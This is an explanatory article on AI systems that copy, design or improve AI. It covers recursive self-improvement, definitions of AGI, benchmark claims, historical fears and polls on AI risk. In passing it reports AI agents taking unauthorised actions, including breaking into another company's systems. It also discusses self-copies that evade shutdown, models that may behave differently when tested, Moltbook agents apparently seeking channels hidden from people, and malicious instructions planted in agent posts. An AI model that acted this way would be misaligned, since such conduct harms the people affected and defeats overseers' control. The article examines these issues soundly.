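# AI that makes AI: why people fear it, and whether it brings artificial general intelligence closer

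## How an AI can make an AI, and what separates narrow from general AI

"AI creating AI" loosely describes several ways an artificial intelligence (AI) system can help produce or alter an AI system, sometimes itself. The idea dates back to at least the 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann worked out a theory of self-reproducing machines. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently capable machine could design still better machines. The best-known working examples date from 2017 onwards, and many people take each new one as a sign of approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Whether an example supports that conclusion depends on what the system made and how wide a range of tasks the result can handle.

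Most of these systems contain a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs well, so they store what it has learned. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that first learns to predict how a text continues. Engineers then surround it with ordinary software that writes its prompts, gives it tools and a memory, checks its answers and decides whether to try again. Developers call this software agent code, a scaffold or a harness. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, points out that when people say a model knows something, they sometimes mean the weights alone and sometimes the weights and the software together, and that whether the claim is true can depend on which they mean. Claims about AI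 improving AI are ambiguous in the same way.

### Four meanings of "AI creating AI"

In self-replication, a system makes a working copy of itself. A language model does this by copying its weights and agent code to another computer and starting them there. The copy may be hard to find or switch off, which raises concerns about control, but copying does not make either instance more capable.

Designing another model is a different activity, in which the system proposes the structure or settings of a separate network and a person or another program trains it. The new network may perform better than the system that designed it, but that system is no better at designing networks than before.

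A system can also change its own code or weights. Changing its code is like a cook correcting their own recipe card, and changing its weights is like practising a dish until it becomes habit. Of the four methods, this is the closest to what people usually mean by self-improvement. How much the system improves depends on what the change affects, just as a better note about salt may improve only one soup.

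In the broadest sense, an AI makes an AI by doing the research that leads to its successor, such as writing training code, preparing data, running experiments and judging the results. People and machines share this work in AI laboratories. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described the situation in October 2025 as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, which quotes him, found that people still set the goals, designed the experiments and decided which changes counted as progress. The machines' share of the work has grown in the year or so since.

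### What makes improvement recursive

Design, self-modification and research can each be repeated, but repetition produces the runaway process that Good had in mind only if each improvement makes the next one easier. Sunehag turns this requirement into a test with two conditions. First, the old system must have helped produce the new one, meaning that changing some part of the old system would have changed how the new one came about. Second, the new system must be better at making improvements. Given the same task, outside information and way of counting work, it must either make a comparable further improvement with less work than the old system would need, or make a larger improvement with the same resources. Sunehag calls one such step positive recursive gain, and uses the term recursive self-improvement for a chain of systems in which every step passes the test.

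In symbols, let W(n) be the least work that the nth system in a chain needs in order to produce an improvement of an agreed size over itself. The step from system n to system n + 1 shows recursive gain, in the version where work falls, when

W(n + 1) < W(n).

The words "over itself" mean that Sunehag measures each improvement from the system that produced it, not from a fixed score. If the target were a fixed score of 60, a better program might reach it with little effort simply because it already scores 59.

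Three imaginary projects each raise a program's score from 50 to 65, adding five points per round. The testers consider these gains comparable. In every round, the current version of the program produces the next.

| Round | Score | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 to 55 | 100 hours | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| 2 | 55 to 60 | 100 hours | 80 hours | 130 hours |
| 3 | 60 to 65 | 100 hours | 64 hours | 170 hours |

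Project A's program improves repeatedly and writes its own successors, but the version that does the third round is no better at improving programs than the original was. In Project B, each version needs a fifth less work than the one before it, so the gains are recursive over these rounds. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell the two projects apart.

In Project C, each gain takes more work than the last, but progress can still speed up if the laboratory adds computers. Suppose it runs one computer in round 1, two in round 2 and four in round 3, and the work divides evenly among them. The rounds then take 100, 65 and about 43 hours. Sunehag argues that AI development can follow this pattern, because stronger models help people produce code and training tasks faster, which enlarges the supply of material for later models. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, reported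 7.38 billion commits (saved changes) in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier.

Whether a gain is recursive also depends on whether one counts researchers' time or machine time. Suppose one round of improvement takes 100 researcher-hours and 1,000 machine-hours, and the next takes 40 researcher-hours and 3,000 machine-hours. The project speeds up if researchers are the bottleneck, even though each improvement now needs more computation. Sunehag therefore proposes counting the two resources separately.

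A system can pass the test without coming close to an explosion. A series of 100, 99 and 98 hours would pass, and a chain may stop after a few steps. If work comes in whole units, a system that starts by needing 100 of them can reduce the work needed for the same gain at most 99 times. After that, the chain could continue only through larger gains or a change in how much outside help the system gets.

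Meeting the criterion for recursive improvement doesn't require much breadth either. One of Sunehag's examples is a procedure that meets the criterion, though all it does is look up words, written in ones and zeros, in an unordered catalogue. As it searches, it divides the entries into groups and keeps the groups, so later searches start from a partly sorted catalogue. Over a finite series of requests, each round brings two more words within reach of a fixed budget and takes less work than the round before. If the first division made in one round is undone, the next round loses its saving, which confirms that the saving came from the procedure's own earlier work.

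### Narrow and general AI

A narrow AI performs well on one task or a limited family of tasks. A chess engine may beat every human player and still be unable to draft a letter. AGI means broad human-level ability, and Financial Express distinguishes this level of ability from the process of recursive self-improvement. A system that specialises in programming and machine-learning research might improve itself with little skill at anything else. A system with broad human-level ability might be unable to improve itself because it lacks access to its own code or the computing power to make use of it.

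Researchers and companies disagree about how broad an AI has to be to count as general. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term AGI began in technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted. Three definitions have been especially influential, and they require quite different evidence.

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The evidence for AGI in this sense would be AI systems doing most paid work better than the people who now do it, without close supervision. A score on puzzles is at best indirect evidence. The definition leaves unclear whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages, and whether a system with no body could qualify. Sunehag's own definition is stricter in that it covers all economically valuable work rather than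 most, but looser in that it includes only cognitive work.

Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale instead of a threshold in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They rate a system's performance from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through "competent" (at least the median skilled adult), "expert" (the 90th percentile) and "virtuoso" (the 99th) to "superhuman". They also rate its breadth, which is whether it reaches that level on one set of tasks or on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The best chess engines are superhuman but narrow, while the chatbots of 2023 were general but only at the emerging level. Evidence for AGI on this scale comes from comparing a system with skilled people on many different tasks, and a claim to have achieved AGI is incomplete unless it names the level.

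In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Drawing on the psychology of human intelligence, they divide that standard into ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, long-term memory, and processing sights and sounds. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored close to zero on storing new long-term memories. Supporting a claim of AGI would require test results for all ten abilities, and a high score in mathematics could not make up for a lack of memory.

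A system could meet one of these standards and fail another. An AI that did most office work well but forgot every conversation overnight might come close to OpenAI's definition, at least if physical jobs did not count, but it would still fall short of Hendrycks's.

### GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI had arrived

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On the same day ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, released the model's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all of the games, and about 500 members of the public had played them beforehand to establish how many actions a person needs. A few months earlier, the best models scored close to zero. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus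 4.7.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter" harness. The weights were the same, and the difference came from the harness, which is the software around the model. The standard harness, used for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself. The adapter also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long conversations so that earlier work stayed available.

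The software had a very large effect. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison that spread most widely in September put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, but Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase for a single generation of models.

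ARC Prize considers the higher score legitimate because, in its view, the two harnesses measure different things. One compares models under identical conditions, and the other measures what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. In the adapter, Astra at its maximum setting also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This surprised the foundation, which had expected people to keep their lead in learning from little experience.

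Larger claims followed immediately. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told a news conference that people might look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as saying, "I think it might be about this model". Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Huang had already said this about earlier systems in March, when Kahn (2026) observed in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that nobody could agree on what the term meant. Brockman's reply to Huang was little more precise. He said the AGI era was beginning, whether people credited this model, the last one or the next one (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

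ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human, and Astra had shown human efficiency at learning only one kind of game. These games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance. When the foundation launched the test, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. However, it called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation.

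The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus largely agreed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the system impressive and probably a real advance, and was pleased that it built explicit symbolic models of the games, an approach he had urged for years. But he wrote that nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust this ability was or how the system worked, and he expected it to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks, where answers cannot be checked automatically. After Huang's post, he complained that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. Fortune (2026) reports that he also questioned Huang's motive, because OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that Marcus proposed as a yardstick ten tasks from his 2024 bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and thought Astra might manage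 one or two of them.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* raises a fair objection to that test, though the consultancy itself accepts the claim that AGI has arrived. It notes that Marcus helped develop the ten-ability definition published by Hendrycks and colleagues, then turned to a harder list, several items of which look more like superintelligence than ordinary human ability. If critics make the test harder whenever a system comes close to passing, no system can ever count as AGI. But this objection applies only to Marcus's choice of test and doesn't support Huang's claim, because he named no test.

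The evidence for Astra was incomplete under all three definitions above. Testing it against OpenAI's own standard would require evidence about paid work, but EconoTimes (2026) reports that OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional tasks. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that OpenAI's definitions exposed serious flaws in the claims about Astra. On the scale of levels, results from a single type of game are weak evidence of breadth. In the ten-ability profile, success at ARC-AGI-3 is mainly evidence of reasoning about new problems and doesn't establish most of the other abilities.

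Other models soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% on ARC-AGI-3 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 and, in November, 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. The choice of harness changed Astra's result by 37 points, so these figures can be meaningfully compared with its 62.7% only if the harness was the same. The same list also shows that a high score on one test does not necessarily mean a model is general. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test in the series, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

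The claims also continued, in more careful language. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked whether Anthropic's new model was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. He answered "almost". With less than an hour of his time, the model found a research question about company registration fees, gathered the data and wrote a paper that he thought was close to a real contribution. The paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. It also failed to preregister the study as he had asked. Its course website on literature was accurate but dull until he told it so. These are failures of judgement more than of knowledge. Mollick's definition also leaves out physical work, dealings with other people and most actual jobs. In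 *AI #197*, published in early December, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) found GPT-6.2, which had the perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. He went on working mostly with an older model from Anthropic.

### Four questions to ask of any case

Reports that an AI has built, copied or improved an AI become much easier to assess once one has answers to the following.

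- What did the AI make or change? It may have produced a copy of itself, a separate model, new agent code, new weights, or one part of a research project that people completed.
- Who set the goal, and who judged the result? Many systems work against an evaluator, an automatic test or score that separates good attempts from bad ones. If people wrote the evaluator, they chose the direction of the improvement, and a gain in the score may not carry over to anything that the evaluator does not measure.
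- Did the gain help to produce the next gain? A rising score is compatible with Project A as well as Project B. What one needs to know is whether the improved system did the next round of improvement with less work, or got more out of the same work.
- Could the system do more kinds of task afterwards? The evidence for this has to come from tasks outside the ones on which the improvement took place.

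## Why machines that make machines frighten people

The fear of machines that make other machines is older than the computer. Writers had described it in some detail by the 1860s, and much of what they described reappears in the news coverage and opinion polls of 2026. But the fear includes several different worries. People may fear losing control of a machine, or fear that nobody will need people any more, and evidence about one worry often has little bearing on the other.

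### Butler, Čapek and Asimov

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published "Darwin among the Machines", a letter by Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler applied Charles Darwin's theory of evolution, published less than four years earlier, to machinery. Machines were changing much faster than any animal, he argued, and engineers kept giving them more power to regulate themselves, so people were creating their own successors. He thought the machines would look after people as people look after horses and dogs, because the machines would still need people to tend them. He feared that people would depend on machines a little more every day until nobody could reverse it. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this had become impossible, human servitude had already begun.

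Butler also noticed that machines already helped to make machines. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he answered the objection that they cannot reproduce without human help. He pointed out that red clover depends on the bumblebee for pollination, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. By this reasoning, a machine that needs engineers to build its successor is already reproducing, and the engineers play the part of the bee. The comparison fits today's AI laboratories better than it fitted the steam engine, because people and AI systems now share the work on the next model. But engineers, unlike bees, choose what the next generation will be like and can stop building it.

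Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. Its Robots are artificial people of flesh and blood, made in a factory as cheap workers. As they take over all the work, people stop having children. The Robots then revolt and kill everyone except Alquist, a builder who still works with his hands. But Robots wear out after about twenty years and cannot have children, and a human character has burnt the only copy of the formula for making them. They beg Alquist to rediscover it, but he can't. At the end, two Robots fall in love, and only then does their kind seem to have a future.

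Almost everyone in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* means well. The factory's manager wants to free people from toil, and the woman who burns the formula for making Robots hopes that people will have children again. Čapek later wrote that he had been more interested in people than in Robots. The disaster begins before the Robots revolt, when a society that valued people as workers no longer needs them.

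Stories about robots turning on their makers were already common when Isaac Asimov, an American biochemist and science-fiction writer, began writing about robots around 1940. He called the expectation that robots would do this the "Frankenstein complex". In Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, Victor Frankenstein destroys the mate he is building for his creature because he fears that the two would have children. Asimov thought the fear of robots was harmful because it could keep people from using helpful machines. He expected engineers to build safeguards into robots, just as knife makers add hilts to knives. His fictional robots obey a set of laws, the first of which forbids them to injure a human being.

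The stories are less reassuring than the argument, because many depend on the laws having unforeseen consequences. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), mathematicians design an artificial brain that helps them design a more complicated one. After ten such steps, no person can check the result. The resulting machines run the world economy well, and they quietly remove their opponents from positions of influence. Asimov's heroine, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin, regards this as good news.

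### The arguments for alarm and the replies to them

**Copies and the off switch.** Operators can switch a program off if they know every computer it is running on. When a system copies itself to other computers, they lose track of where it is running, and a single surviving copy can make more. If investigators have a 99% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, their chance of finding all of a hundred copies is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37%.

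Real searches, however, would not be independent. The copies would share weights and much of their agent code, so finding one would help investigators recognise the rest. The most capable models also need many specialised chips, whose owners supply the electricity and expect to be paid, so a runaway copy would be much harder to hide than a computer virus. This protection will weaken if developers can fit dangerous abilities into models that run on ordinary computers.

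One fear is that AI systems will improve faster than people can check them. If an AI system proposes a thousand changes to its successor in a day and a careful engineer can review twenty, the laboratory needs fifty engineers to keep up. If the output doubles, the laboratory must double the number of reviewers, accept delays or check less. A company that accepts delays may fall behind a competitor that doesn't. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of AI companies, warns that progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

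People can stay in control without reading every change. Automatic tests can reject many bad changes, engineers can examine a sample of the rest, and a slow review before release protects the public however fast the earlier work went, though it does not protect anyone from what a system does inside the company before then. AI systems can also check one another, and may have to. Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, said in September that people could no longer monitor the work of AI agents without help from AI, according to a Korean report by 정 (2026), *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*. But a checker adds little if it misses the same problems as the system it is checking. These arrangements leave the final decision with people, which some critics consider the one thing nobody should give up. A physics professor quoted in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'*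 (2026) calls full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

One fear is that nobody will understand a network that no person designed. An engineer who designs a bridge knows which parts carry the load, and can therefore predict what will happen in a storm worse than any the bridge has met. Users of a network that an AI designed know only how it behaved in tests. This is largely true of networks that people design as well, because their weights come from training and researchers can interpret them only in part. An AI designer makes a system that was already hard to understand somewhat harder. People can sometimes use things safely without understanding them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it acts. But tests may be a less reliable guide to the safety of a sufficiently capable AI system, because, unlike aspirin, it might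 recognise a test and behave differently during it.

**Inherited flaws.** If a model wrote the training examples for its successor and also graded the result, any bias it had would shape the examples and make it a poor judge of what had gone wrong. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) how hard it can be to see a trait being passed on. They gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the sequences contained no reference to owls.

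The effect largely disappeared when the two models did not share a starting point, which suggests a remedy. A laboratory can have an unrelated model produce or judge the training material, and reserve tests that the parent system has never seen. Inheritance can also be useful, because a successor may keep its predecessor's good behaviour. An inherited flaw is most worrying when it lowers no test score, because nothing would prompt anyone to look for it.

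The fear of losing standing applies even if nothing goes wrong. If machines design everything, including better machines, people have no part in making the world they live in. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes an interview in which Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, calmly said that nearly everyone on Earth would become permanently unemployable and live on welfare. He agreed that people should be angry with him. Drawing on a poll of just over 2,000 Americans by the firm Blue Rose Research, Teslo argues that the public does not want Silicon Valley's idea of utopia.

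Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, yet people still play the game and admire those who play it well. This suggests that people can keep some self-respect when machines outperform them, but they could still lose influence. Governments and employers have to take notice of workers partly because they need the work those people do, and they don't need people's hobbies in the same way.

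### Research on the fear

Most research on these fears concerns robots or AI in general. For *"Scary Robots"* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed a nationally representative sample of people in the UK. They described eight common stories about the future of AI, four hopeful and four fearful, and asked how people felt about each. The fearful ones included AI making people obsolete and AI rising up against them, both of which happen in *R.U.R.* Only two stories, about AI making life easier and making it longer, excited people more than they worried them. When the researchers asked what AI was, 42% gave a plausible definition and 25% thought it meant robots. Respondents generally felt they had no control over how AI developed.

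An experiment by Jakub Złotowski, Kumar Yogeeswaran and Christoph Bartneck (2017) bears more directly on the fear of machines that act without people. Participants watched videos of robots, and some of them learned that the robots could disregard human commands. Although the robots had done no harm, this group saw robots as a greater threat to jobs, safety and what makes humans distinctive, and was more opposed to robotics research.

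Airlie Hilliard and two co-authors argue in *Are the robots taking over?* (2024) that people's views of AI depend on how much they know about it, how close they are to it, whether they have a general or a specific use in mind, and how the media present it. They consider a lack of education about AI a main cause of existential fear. To show that the danger is small, they cite AI experts, who put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 3%, and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), who put it at 0.38%. Many people would still find 3% alarming. The paper does not test its argument, and two of its three authors work for Holistic AI, which sells services for managing AI risk. Ignorance also cannot explain all of the fear, because some of the most worried people work in AI laboratories.

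### Facebook's bargaining chatbots

In 2017, researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained pairs of chatbots to divide hats, balls and books between them. Each bot had private values for the items. In an imaginary round with one hat, two books and three balls, the first bot might value the hat at 4 points, each book at 3 and the balls at nothing. The second might value the hat at 1, the books at nothing and each ball at 3. If they bargain well, the first takes the hat and the books for 10 points and the second takes the balls for 9.

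The bots began by imitating written negotiations between people. They then practised with each other through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to a higher score. The score depended on which items a bot ended up with, not on the quality of its English, and their messages turned into strings such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, compared this to a shorthand in which saying "the" five times means wanting five of something (The Independent, *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking*, 2017). Kahn's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026) explains a message that began "i i can i i i" as a claim to three items, with the rest going to the other bot.

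A Facebook spokesperson told The Atlantic that such conversations sometimes still ended in a successful deal. The linguist Mark Liberman quoted that report in a June 2017 Language Log post, *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*. He was willing to call the bots' system a language in the loose sense of "machine language", but he doubted that it had the word and sentence structure of a human language. He was also willing to bet that nothing directly descended from it would exist in ten years.

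The alarm came later that summer. The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* recounts that the Sun asked whether machines were taking over and an Australian television channel spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency". The researchers had changed the experiment because they wanted bots that could bargain with people, and a private shorthand was useless for that. Many reports suggested instead that they had shut the bots down out of fear. The Independent later amended its article to give the real reason.

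Accounts differ on what the researchers had to repair. The Register describes a software bug, while The Independent and Kahn explain that nothing in the training gave the bots a reason to keep to English. The second explanation is more convincing because it accounts for the kind of gibberish that appeared. It also makes the episode slightly less trivial than the debunkers suggested, because a system that learns from a score can lose anything the score leaves out. Here, people lost the ability to follow what the bots were doing. But people had chosen both the game and the score, and the bots had learned only to bargain over hats, balls and books. Within months, journalists wrote similar headlines announcing that Google's AutoML, a program that designed image classifiers, had produced an "AI child".

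Something similar happened in early 2026 with Moltbook, a website like Reddit on which only AI agents could post. Some agents appeared to ask for encrypted channels where people could not read their messages, and Elon Musk declared that these were "the very early stages of the singularity". Batra told Kahn that it felt like watching the same film again, with people determined to find intentions in behaviour that had a mechanical explanation. This time the explanation was different. Facebook's bots had drifted from English because practice rewarded them for efficient bargaining, whereas the models behind Moltbook's agents were no longer learning. Their training data included a great deal of science fiction and many Reddit posts, and a bot in a story or a person on Reddit might well ask for privacy. The data probably included press coverage of the Facebook bots too. It was also unclear how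 many posts the agents had written unprompted. One researcher checked three of the most widely shared screenshots and found that two were linked to people marketing messaging apps for AI, while the third showed a post that did not exist. Moltbook did carry more ordinary risks. The agents could act on their users' computers, one analysis found hidden malicious instructions in 2.6% of posts, and the security firm Wiz found an open database containing 1.5 million access keys.

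### The polls of September 2026

Over the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that some of their agents had taken unauthorised actions, including breaking into another company's systems. In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", in a post viewed more than 70 million times, according to The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive then called for slower development. Three national polls of American adults followed within about two weeks. The details below come from The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Quinnipiac's dates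 and sample come from Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*.

| Poll | Dates in September | Sample and margin of error | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13 to 15 | 2,064 online, ±2.2 points | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 | 1,277 online, ±3 points | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worried that they have not |
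| Quinnipiac | 24 to 27 | 1,202, ±3.5 points | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

The two figures of 73% measure different things. Reuters/Ipsos asked about the companies' precautions and about serious harm, which need not mean extinction. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about human survival, not how likely they thought extinction was. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be very concerned. Politico's question comes closer to measuring likelihood. Its three highest answers add up to 63%, which news reports rounded up to "about two-thirds", but the largest group of people within that 63% chose only a moderate risk.

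Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers concerned people more. People using AI to harm humanity worried 52%, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm, and 2% volunteered that neither would happen. Since respondents had to pick one, the 33% are not the only people who fear AI acting by itself. The result does mean that the typical American is more afraid of what other people will do with AI than of the machine in *R.U.R.*

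There is little evidence that the summer's news caused these results. In September, 53% of people polled by Quinnipiac said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. The figure was 55% in March, before the incidents, after rising 11 points over the preceding year (Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). The share who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, which is within the margin of error. However, Quinnipiac's question about daily life might not capture a growing fear of extinction, and 69% of the people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown.

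Support for slowing AI development was broad, but its size depended on the options each poll offered. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slower development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing because AI was already "good enough" and continuing for its benefits, and they preferred the pause by 48% to 31%. Quinnipiac offered four options; 47% wanted to slow down, and 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans wanted slower development but not a halt. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI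 is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)).

American voters differed less by party in how much they feared AI than in whether they wanted to pause it. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports Politico's finding that 17% of both Trump and Harris voters in the 2024 presidential election thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Harris voters favoured a pause by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were almost evenly divided, at 44% to 40%. Public First asked the same questions of more than 2,000 people in each of five other countries. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report, covers the results from Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the United States. In each country, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk, and between 45.1% and 50.8% supported a pause. On average, 12% considered humanity's destruction almost certain, so Americans were more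 pessimistic than average.

These questions do not mention AI that copies, designs or improves AI. In the closest one, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban "superintelligent" programs. The bill's sponsors describe such programs as able to surpass human thought and resist attempts to shut them down. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. But a voter could support the bill only because of the pause.

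General polls therefore cannot show how much of the public's fear concerns AI making AI. Different fears mix easily. For example, Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took part in the October poll, told the Associated Press that his greatest worry was losing his job to self-driving lorries. He then brought up the film *Terminator*, in which, he said, robots "came back and killed everybody".

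### What AI researchers worry about

The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. The fullest account is Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Cybernews described recursive self-improvement as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which can then do the same with little human intervention. Among the researchers, 26.2% said this already existed, another 21.4% expected it within two years, and 2.9% thought it would never happen. When asked whether a self-improving system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% found this very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible.

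The 26.2% probably reflects how people define self-improvement as much as it reflects the technology. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some people see the use of AI in AI research as the start of I. J. Good's feedback loop, while others see ordinary tools in a process that people run. The New Indian Express states that self-improving systems of the kind Coxon feared do not exist. A researcher who counts any substantial help from AI as self-improvement will disagree with one who, like Sunehag, requires each gain to make the next one easier.

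When Cybernews asked for the greatest risk of the next ten years, the researchers ranked the risks in much the same order as the public. Misuse by people came first (37.9%), followed by structural effects such as the concentration of power (28.2%) and AI pursuing goals that its designers did not intend (20.4%). Nearly half, 48.5%, expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, yet more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher (Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*). A person can expect a good outcome and still think that a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe is far too high. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, takes roughly that view of extinction, putting its probability at 10% or more and calling this "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety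 risk*).

Among the Cybernews respondents, 39.2% wanted to slow development and 15.7% wanted to halt it temporarily. This matches the majority for slowing or stopping reported in November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). The survey is too small to represent the field. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points, and researchers who answer an online survey about AI risk may differ from those who ignore it.

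For *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Severin Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies and American universities. Twenty of them ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 17 of the interviews, researchers worried that AI would advance faster than institutions could understand it and respond. Six researchers thought that whoever first achieved recursive improvement might gain a permanent lead over everyone else. Secrecy added to the concern, because only four of the 20 who gave a clear view thought companies would publicly release models capable of AI research.

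The interviewees disagreed about how close any of this was. Of the 21 who addressed the point clearly, 12 thought that existing trends would continue until AI could match the labour of human AI researchers. People at the leading companies took recursive self-improvement more seriously than academics did. Interviewees suggested that believers are more likely to join these companies, that employees see progress at first hand, and that the companies want to impress investors. Many Americans also suspect the companies' motives. In Politico's poll, 26% regarded AI leaders' warnings of human extinction as marketing, though about half thought the leaders meant what they said.

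At some point in their interviews, 16 of Field's 25 researchers also expressed doubt about the "recursive" part, the idea that improvements would feed on one another and run away. Since 20 had ranked automated AI research among the gravest risks, at least 11 expressed both views, so their alarm did not depend on an intelligence explosion. Eighteen of the 25 worried that self-improvement would amplify existing dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and leave less time to respond. "It just speeds up other threat models," one told Field.

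## Google's AutoML, 2017: a program that designed image classifiers

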